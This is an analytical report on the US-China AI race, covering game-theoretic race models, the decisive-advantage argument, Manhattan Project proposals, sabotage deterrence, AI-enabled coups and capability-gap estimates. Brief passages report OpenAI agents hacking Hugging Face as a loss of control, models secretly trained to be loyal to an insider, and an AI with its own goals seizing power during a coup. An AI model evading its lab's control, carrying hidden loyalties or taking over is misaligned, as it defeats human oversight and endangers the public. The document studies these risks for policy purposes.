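Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. A strong team that can't see its rivals relies on its strength and takes precautions, but one that sees a rival close behind has to drop them. The race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption as close to the truth, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. It is much less realistic now that companies can test their models against each other's. Even in the original model, making every team's capability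 known can reduce the risk when both enmity and µ are low.

### What luck changes

In the 2013 model, the side with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck through a number they call decisiveness. A side whose score is 0.1 higher after subtracting its safety has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10, and 99% if it is 50. Cutting corners is very tempting when a small lead almost guarantees victory, but it gains a country little when luck matters a lot, so the country takes more care.

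Adding luck to the model also reverses much of the result on information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less. In one of their simulations, private knowledge became safer above a decisiveness of about 6, the level at which a side that is 0.1 ahead has a 65% chance of winning.

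The researchers illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it made the Americans hurry. These cases help explain the model but don't test it, because the researchers picked them to fit.

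### Waiting, and laggards who might still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two countries to use a new technology. Each country can wait while it learns more, use its most powerful version at once, or use a weaker version that it understands better. In the model, a disaster is always worse for both countries than losing the race.

In Armstrong's model, the leader is safest when it is far ahead, but in this newer model a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A country that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can use a safer version. The danger comes from a country that is behind, still has a decent chance of winning if it cuts corners on safety, and badly wants to stop its rival from winning. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. This could describe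 China, whose labs are behind but capable, but only if its leaders see an American victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both countries always use the most powerful version of the technology if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they hold back. Safety research that cut the chance from 25% to 15% would make a disaster more likely, because the countries would start using a version they had avoided. Further improvements would reduce the risk. This is a reason to watch how governments respond to safety research, but hardly a reason to stop the research, since at high enmity countries may use the dangerous version anyway.

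*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who say a country has no choice but to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised this game in 1950. It later got its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

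*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a simple way to check whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country can develop AGI carefully or rush. A country that rushes while the other is careful improves its chance of being first, but if either country rushes, both risk harm from accidents, misuse or conflict.

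Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both countries rush or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one rushes, its chance is 75%. The table shows one country's expected payoff with a small shared cost and with a larger one. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
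| It rushes, its rival is careful | 7 | 5 |
| Both rush | 5 | 3 |
| It is careful, its rival rushes | 3 | 1 |

With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is careful, a player gets 7 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the player gets 5 by rushing and 3 by being careful. Both players therefore rush and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful.

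With a shared cost of 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. Care is now the best response to care (a payoff of 6 rather than 5), while rushing is still the best response to rushing (3 rather than 1). Careful development and a race are both stable, but both countries prefer careful development. The game changes at a shared cost of 2 because, before that cost is subtracted, a country gains 2 by rushing alone. Its chance of winning rises by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than losing.

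### Why beliefs about the rival matter

In a stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Countries need less trust in each other when both would lose more from a disaster. With a shared loss of 3, being careful is the better choice only if a country is more than 67% sure that its rival will also be careful. With a shared loss of 5, the threshold falls to 40%.

A country's choice also depends on how it thinks its rival sees the risk. Suppose Washington puts the shared cost at 3 but thinks Beijing puts it at 1. Washington will expect Beijing to rush whatever Washington does, so it will rush too. It will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it prefers mutual care and would stick to it. If Beijing makes the same mistake about Washington, they will race although neither wants to. Han and co-authors similarly warn that belief in an AI race can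 lead people to cut corners on safety, whether or not the race is real.

Public statements alone are unlikely to fix this. China's leaders have called for human control of AI, but a government that planned to rush could say the same. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each country needs ways to check what the other is doing if they are to cooperate.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control. If that outcome would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the outcome's probability passes 10%. If it would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, which seems to answer the argument that America must race because a Chinese victory would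 be terrible.

It answers them only partly, because fear of losing still affects how much a country needs to trust its rival. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71% sure. Fear of China can therefore keep a race going even when both countries would prefer to stop.

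Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the possibility that a country would pause even if its rival kept going. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race where small leads matter a lot, their formulas give three outcomes:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
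- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one country is well ahead, there can be a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The team chose the 15% figure from surveys of experts who disagree widely. But the team writes that the room for a pause currently looks limited, which a campaigner would not want to find.

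Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view without relying on particular numbers. They argue that if superhuman AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy at home. This is a good reply to people who expect such an advantage, but it is weaker against those who expect AI to bring large, ordinary gains, because the dangers would probably be smaller too.

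Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that the extra danger from rushing is small compared with the advantage of being first. Someone who thinks AI could easily cause a global catastrophe can't consistently say that the structure of the game forces everyone to race, unless they also think the rival can't be trusted or doesn't see the danger.

### Is there one prize?

Armstrong's model has a single prize, and enmity measures how much losing it hurts. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two countries are bitter rivals or because losing would endanger them. If rivals can quickly replicate an advance, as DeepSeek did with o1, losing does less harm and there is less reason to cut corners on safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Abraham and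 colleagues add that coming second could even be an advantage if the follower can learn from the leader's work.

Full enmity also seems too extreme to describe public opinion, since most Americans don't expect a more powerful China to make their own lives worse. But presidents and generals make these decisions, and they may see far more at stake.

### Is there one finish line?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race without a finish line, because AI companies keep releasing new systems and no particular system has to end the race. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies but think it may also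 fit competition between the United States and China.

When the risk is low, the firms race, and both prefer this to slowing down together. When the risk is high, slowing down together is stable, but permanent racing isn't. In between, either can happen, much as in a stag hunt. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too. Both firms would do better by slowing down together, but neither can bring this about by slowing down first if its rival always races.

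These firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk that seems low to them could still be far too high for everyone else. A firm that also cared about the public would find restraint more attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a very different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. If firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, one can secretly speed up and build a lead before the other responds. In the middle range, this can make restraint impossible to sustain. Information is dangerous in a single contest because a leader can see how close its rival is, but in a continuing contest each side can also use it to catch the other cheating. Real AI development looks more like a continuing contest, so openness about unreleased models is more likely to help than the 2013 result suggests.

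Repeated choices don't guarantee cooperation, though. In Abraham and colleagues' model, where countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, care is easier to sustain if it also brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Leaders who believe that AGI is only months away have less reason to value those earlier benefits. Root (2026), another RAND author, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accounting for risks that build up over time could make cooperation more attractive.

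Dropping the assumption that a race ends when one side wins can also make it look more dangerous. In Armstrong's model the loser harms nobody, but a real loser may keep testing its own AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the countries in their model invested less in safety, because each got less of the benefit from its own precautions.

### Does safety always cost speed?

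In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces a team's score by the same amount. This assumption is reasonable for months of testing that delay a release, but much less so for work that makes a model more reliable. Poor safety can also delay a team. Better safeguards might have spared Anthropic the shutdown of Fable 5. Abraham and colleagues note that rushing could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows development.

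Some buyers still reward speed. Hegseth wants the US military to put speed first, so a company that sells to it may gain by cutting corners.

Later models often treat safety just as rigidly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same fixed rate for both sides, however much they spend on it. Fudenberg and Koh also fix the speed of safety research, and find that restraint is easier to sustain when that speed is higher. If governments can speed up the research by funding it, they can make a race less dangerous without first winning a rival's trust.

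### Are states single actors?

Most of these models treat a country as one player with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out political contests within each country, such as American presidential elections, which can favor decisions with quick rewards. A leader may also value winning differently than the public does. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that, for an aging decision-maker, superhuman AI might mean the difference between dying and living almost forever.

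Companies matter even more, because they build the AI models. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. Yet the American review of new AI models is officially voluntary, and Beijing has struggled to direct DeepSeek's technical work. Even if Washington and Beijing both chose to proceed carefully, each would still have to make its own companies do so.

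Competition within a country can be dangerous by itself. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources were split among more firms, a larger share went to speed. Above a certain number, the firms kept racing even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety as a familiar effect of competition. Many models find this effect, but most of them assume from the start that safety takes resources away from speed, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

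Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since fewer racers should mean less danger. Governments could cite this to argue for combining their country's labs into one national project. But a rival might find a state-run project more threatening than a group of companies, which would raise enmity. When all teams know each other's capabilities in Armstrong's model, going from five teams at an enmity of 0.5 to two teams at full enmity reduces the risk only from 45% to 42%. The model also leaves out what a government might do to its own citizens with the only frontier AI in the country.

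## Would the winner of a race gain control?

Models of an AI race have to assume what the winner would get. Many people who want their country to win expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate all others. They think this advantage would come from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI will speed up its own development.
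2. The speed-up will turn a small lead into a large one.
3. The leader will be able to convert that lead into military and economic power before rivals catch up or interfere.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If the first has a 50% chance of being true, and each later one has a 50% chance given that those before it are true, the conclusion has only about a 13% chance. But few governments would ignore a 13% chance that a rival was about to gain the power to dominate them.

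### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI already helps researchers build better AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company had published an account of this in September. At the same time, its chief scientist warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

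A decisive advantage would take much more than this. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the critical step as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. Until then, the work people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI could do 46% of all research work instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would take 54% as long, so it would go a little less than twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work.

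OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, so they may soon do 90% of tasks of this length. But longer projects are harder, and experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is. The first premise is already true in a weak form. Its strong form is a forecast, though many experts share it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

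### How a small lead could grow

In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at a Washington think tank, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that one country might never get far ahead of the others. They pointed out that AI had been advancing at a manageable pace and that China was only about six months behind the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short delay could matter enormously once AI does the research. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and the leader automates its research and speeds it up tenfold. By the time its rival can do the same, six months later, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. If automation only doubled the speed of research, the gap would be one year of progress. The second premise therefore depends heavily on how strong a version of the first is true.

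Control also depends on the leader keeping its secrets. A trained model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up a national project, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, the United States could pay for a breakthrough that China then obtains too.

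Automated AI research requires running huge numbers of copies of a model at once, so a country that stole a model but had few chips would advance more slowly than the country that built it. That gives people who expect recursive self-improvement a strong reason to care about export controls on chips, even if they think American labs can't stop spies.

### From better AI to power over rivals

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that year for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if two conditions held. Its military power would have to grow very quickly,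 because rivals could match or interfere with a gradual improvement. Its AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a rival that could still destroy the leading country's cities would not be at its mercy.

Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might do this. It could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them all, or build a missile defense that nothing gets through. They cite an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, from a collection that the think tanks Perry World House and RAND commissioned. Fearon argues that states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Hendrycks and Khoja think the main advantage would come from inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, rather than from any particular weapon.

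New weapons are harder to field than to design. In the example above, the leader has six months before its rival also automates its research. That may be plenty of time to design a missile defense, but it is very little time to build one. Skeptics make the same point about economic power, since even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it has any effect. Cyberweapons are an exception because a country can copy and use them at once. An attack that disabled a rival's nuclear command systems would be the quickest route to dominance, although a rival that foresaw the danger could harden or disconnect those systems.

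Rendall and colleagues also caution that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out the third premise, but it isn't evidence that the premise is true. The third premise currently has the least support of the three.

Belief in the third premise could be dangerous even if the premise is false, because a government that thinks its nuclear weapons will soon be useless has a reason to act while they still work.

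### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

People who accept all three premises often conclude that the US government should run the race itself, or predict that it will. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that officials would seem to be asleep until AI was close to matching human abilities, and would then take charge, with the leading labs merging "voluntarily". According to a summary of the series on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website (2024), he expected some form of government project in 2027 or 2028 because "no startup can handle superintelligence". Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm focused on AI that matches human abilities, so he now has a financial stake in part of his forecast.

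By December 2026 the labs had not merged. They compete fiercely, and the government has instead gained influence over them through contracts, export law and early access to their models. Aschenbrenner was more accurate in putting "voluntarily" in quotation marks, since the labs' participation in the government's reviews of new models is not entirely voluntary either.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally proposed the idea on November 19, 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission can only make recommendations. Katzke and Futerman noted a month later that most American politicians wanted to preserve a general lead in technology, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

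A year later, on November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sounds like the commission's program. The Trump administration's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) says America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, quotes the administration describing the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is under the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project.

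The order sets up something quite different. *Trump Administration launches AI-focused 'Genesis Mission'*, by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists in Washington, describes a platform that will use the government's huge collection of scientific data to train AI models for science. AI agents will then test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity of American research, according to its launch statement (2025).

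The Genesis Mission reflects the commission's fear of losing a race and uses the same comparison to the Manhattan Project, but it is a program for using AI in science, not for building superintelligence. Doubling the productivity of science would be a great achievement, but it is far less than the tenfold speed-up that could create a lead that rivals couldn't close. The mission could still help a later project by giving the government practice in running large AI systems. For now, the claim that Washington has started a Manhattan Project for AI relies more on the comparison than on what the program contains.

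### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would risk war, loss of control of the AI, and the end of democracy at home.

War is a danger because a rival that believed the racers' argument would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories in the hope that the conflict would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

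- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- It might hide the project, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful.

If China can steal the project's results through spying, the project won't produce a lasting lead. If China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

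If the racers' assumptions are right, losing control of the AI would also be more harmful and more likely. An AI that can defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. To get so far ahead of everyone else, it would have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Rendall and colleagues give recent evidence that control is difficult, including the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents. Those agents were far from able to defeat an army, but the hack shows that a leading lab can lose control of its agents.

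Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries would rather hold back together than race, as in a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the paper's table has these two numbers in the reverse of the usual order). With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even weak verification would be enough.

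That threshold looks too low. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments see being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, but their example scores it only one point below a race. If that outcome scored −20 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 72%. They could reply that a race might end just as badly, through war or extinction. Still, the case for weak verification depends on scores that a frightened government wouldn't accept.

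Another of their examples shows why danger alone won't stop a race. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If it thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it will go ahead. The argument against racing therefore depends on both countries having a realistic way to stop.

Katzke and Futerman think states could check whether a rival is building superintelligence, because the project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The claim about data centers is still largely true. The claim about civilian AI is much weaker now that the same companies sell AI to the public and use it to speed up their own research. An inspector can count the buildings from outside, but would need to see inside them to know how many chips are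 serving customers and how many are being used to develop the next model.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to interfere, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. The three reject a Manhattan Project for AI because other powers would try to stop one country from building something that could dominate them. A rival could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers, and finally bomb them. If every country expects this response to its own project, none has much reason to try to dominate the others.

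They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has discouraged nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is practical today. Frontier AI depends on data centers that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with lax security.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that deterrence would work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival may not know which step should trigger an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that governments can't reliably tell how much progress others have made.

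Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line is clear enough. It is crossed when a huge fleet of AIs starts to design the next generation by itself. They expect the process to take months or years from there, which would leave time to respond. They also point out that vague threats can work. American generals have said that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how bad the attack would have to be.

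OpenAI's 2026 figures make that line look less clear. Its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46%, but there was no single moment when AI took over the research. If the rate kept rising, a Chinese general would have to find out what it was, then decide whether 80% or 95% was high enough to justify an attack. Agreed inspections could help, but countries that trusted each other enough to accept them would already have solved much of the problem.

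Another objection, from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that stopping a project leaves a country about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, because the country loses the project either way. A country that sees a 30% chance of getting past the saboteurs might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that rivals could keep raising the pressure. Their reply is a good argument that sabotage could delay a determined country, but not that the threat of sabotage would make it give up.

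Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that under a 2018 policy the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics rely too much on the nuclear comparison, since sabotage would work by stopping a project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them, so the example gives little reason to think either would dare to bomb the other's data centers.

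Rendall and colleagues are similarly unsure about preventive war. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry that an AI race could turn into a war in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

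Whether China would act depends on what its leaders believe. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, but notes that influential people there seem more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong and don't realize it in time, China might not sabotage an American project that was about to succeed. That would avoid a war but remove the restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues are counting on.

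### Preparing to live with a rival's lead

Some strategists want to make losing the race less dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to protect its AI industry from attack and develop defenses against any weapons a rival's AI might produce. The strategy is modeled on the Cold War, when each superpower made its nuclear forces hard to destroy and so had less reason to strike first.

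This advice is useful however the race turns out, and it doesn't require China's agreement or threats against anyone's data centers. But it works best if the third premise is false. If superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, hardened power stations wouldn't protect the country that came second.

Washington hasn't settled on any of these strategies. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, describes the lack of a clear plan to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI as a significant gap. It suggests that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions. If the American government took the idea of a decisive advantage seriously, it would presumably have made such commitments before drawing comparisons to the Manhattan Project.

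### Who would hold the power at home?

Superintelligence would belong to particular people, such as a president, a general or the head of a company, and they might use it against their own country. People who ask whether America or China would control the world tend to overlook this by treating each country as one person. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an AI that could beat foreign armies would have the same advantage over everyone else in the United States. Americans who race to protect democracy from China could therefore lose it to someone in their own country.

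*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the most detailed study of this danger. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and a coup can fail when enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. Forethought, the research group that published the study, says that the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

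Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make this easier:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the person at the top.
- Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If the model later helped to build its successors or ran military systems, the loyalty could spread with it.
- A small group could have AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons that is far better than anyone else's.

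A race makes the last of these much more likely. Today several American companies have models of similar strength, so a plotter at one of them would face opponents with nearly equal tools. A single national project would remove that protection. It would also put the most powerful AI under the control of a few officials working in secret and in a hurry.

No one has staged such a coup, so the evidence is about how one could happen rather than how often they do. The scenario also requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills like strategy and hacking, and an army that depends on that AI. Armies adopt technology slowly, although Hegseth is trying to change that. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to stop the company from limiting what its AI would do, and such limits are one of the protections that Davidson and colleagues want to keep. The dispute doesn't show that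 anyone was planning to seize power.

People who used AI to seize power could also lose it to the AI. A reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that the plotters would have to trust the AI completely, because they couldn't bring in other humans to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would be its best chance to take over. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI therefore have reason to worry about coups too.

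### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit their models from helping with a coup, both in the documents that define how the models should behave and in contracts with governments. They say AI systems should follow the law even when their operators tell them not to. Outside experts should inspect models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with them. Developers should also share their best systems with several independent groups, so that access isn't limited to a few people.

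They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They also recommend that legislatures have their own technical experts. In their view, governments should avoid merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce another risk, and should design any such project so that nobody can use it to seize power.

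The rule about following the law is probably the most important, because it would give AI soldiers the same duty to refuse illegal orders that human soldiers have. It would also be the hardest to agree on. Although the rule is in theory compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", since a coup is illegal, a president may insist in a crisis that an order is lawful, and someone has to decide whether the AI should believe that. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a company that openly left that decision to its model might risk a supply-chain designation.

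Inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties is less controversial, and a government that feared foreign sabotage would want to do it anyway. Buying from several suppliers is also good practice, and would make it harder for one company to control an entire army through hidden instructions. Neither measure would help much against a president who openly demanded obedience from every system.

Most of these safeguards require more people to know what the project is doing, but a Manhattan Project for AI would try to keep almost everyone out. Secrecy that protected a model from Chinese spies would also make it harder for Congress, the courts and rival companies to notice if someone was about to misuse it. Inspectors with security clearances could ease this conflict between secrecy and oversight, as Congress's joint committee on atomic energy did after 1946. But finding and vetting them would take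 time, and a government that believed it was months from winning or losing everything would be tempted to start without them.

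## How far ahead anyone is

A government that believes it is months from winning or losing the AI race needs to know how far ahead or behind it is, but estimates published in 2026 varied widely. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that a new Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had "reset the AI race overnight". Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relayed an estimate of four months. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), on the same site, put the possible gap at up to nine months. The more careful measurements mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones.

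### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May (CAISI (2026)) and for a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in July, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cyber capabilities.

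| Tester | Period or date | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
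| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch's 2026 figure compares open models with closed ones. It is a reasonable substitute for a comparison between China and the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed.

None of these results is more recent than July, and both countries have released stronger models since. The best evidence I have for late 2026 is from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of Arena's November 16–22 ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points. The highest-ranked Chinese model was still Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488.

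The gap is smaller than that rank suggests. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the leader's answers about 56% of the time. American companies also fill several places each with versions of the same model. The ranking may be slow to show Chinese progress, since a new model needs enough votes before it appears.

### How testers turn scores into months

CAISI rates models with a method borrowed from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then rescales the scores so that 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten.

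DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model at DeepSeek's level and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Epoch AI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones for every day in its data, and the answer depends on what counts as catching up. For early 2026, it got four months by counting an open model as level unless the older closed model was clearly better, and six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. A cruder method is to divide the average gap of 8 index points by the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found the frontier had been rising, which gives about seven months. Since the same data can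 produce both, I wouldn't read much into a difference between "four months" and "seven months" in two headlines.

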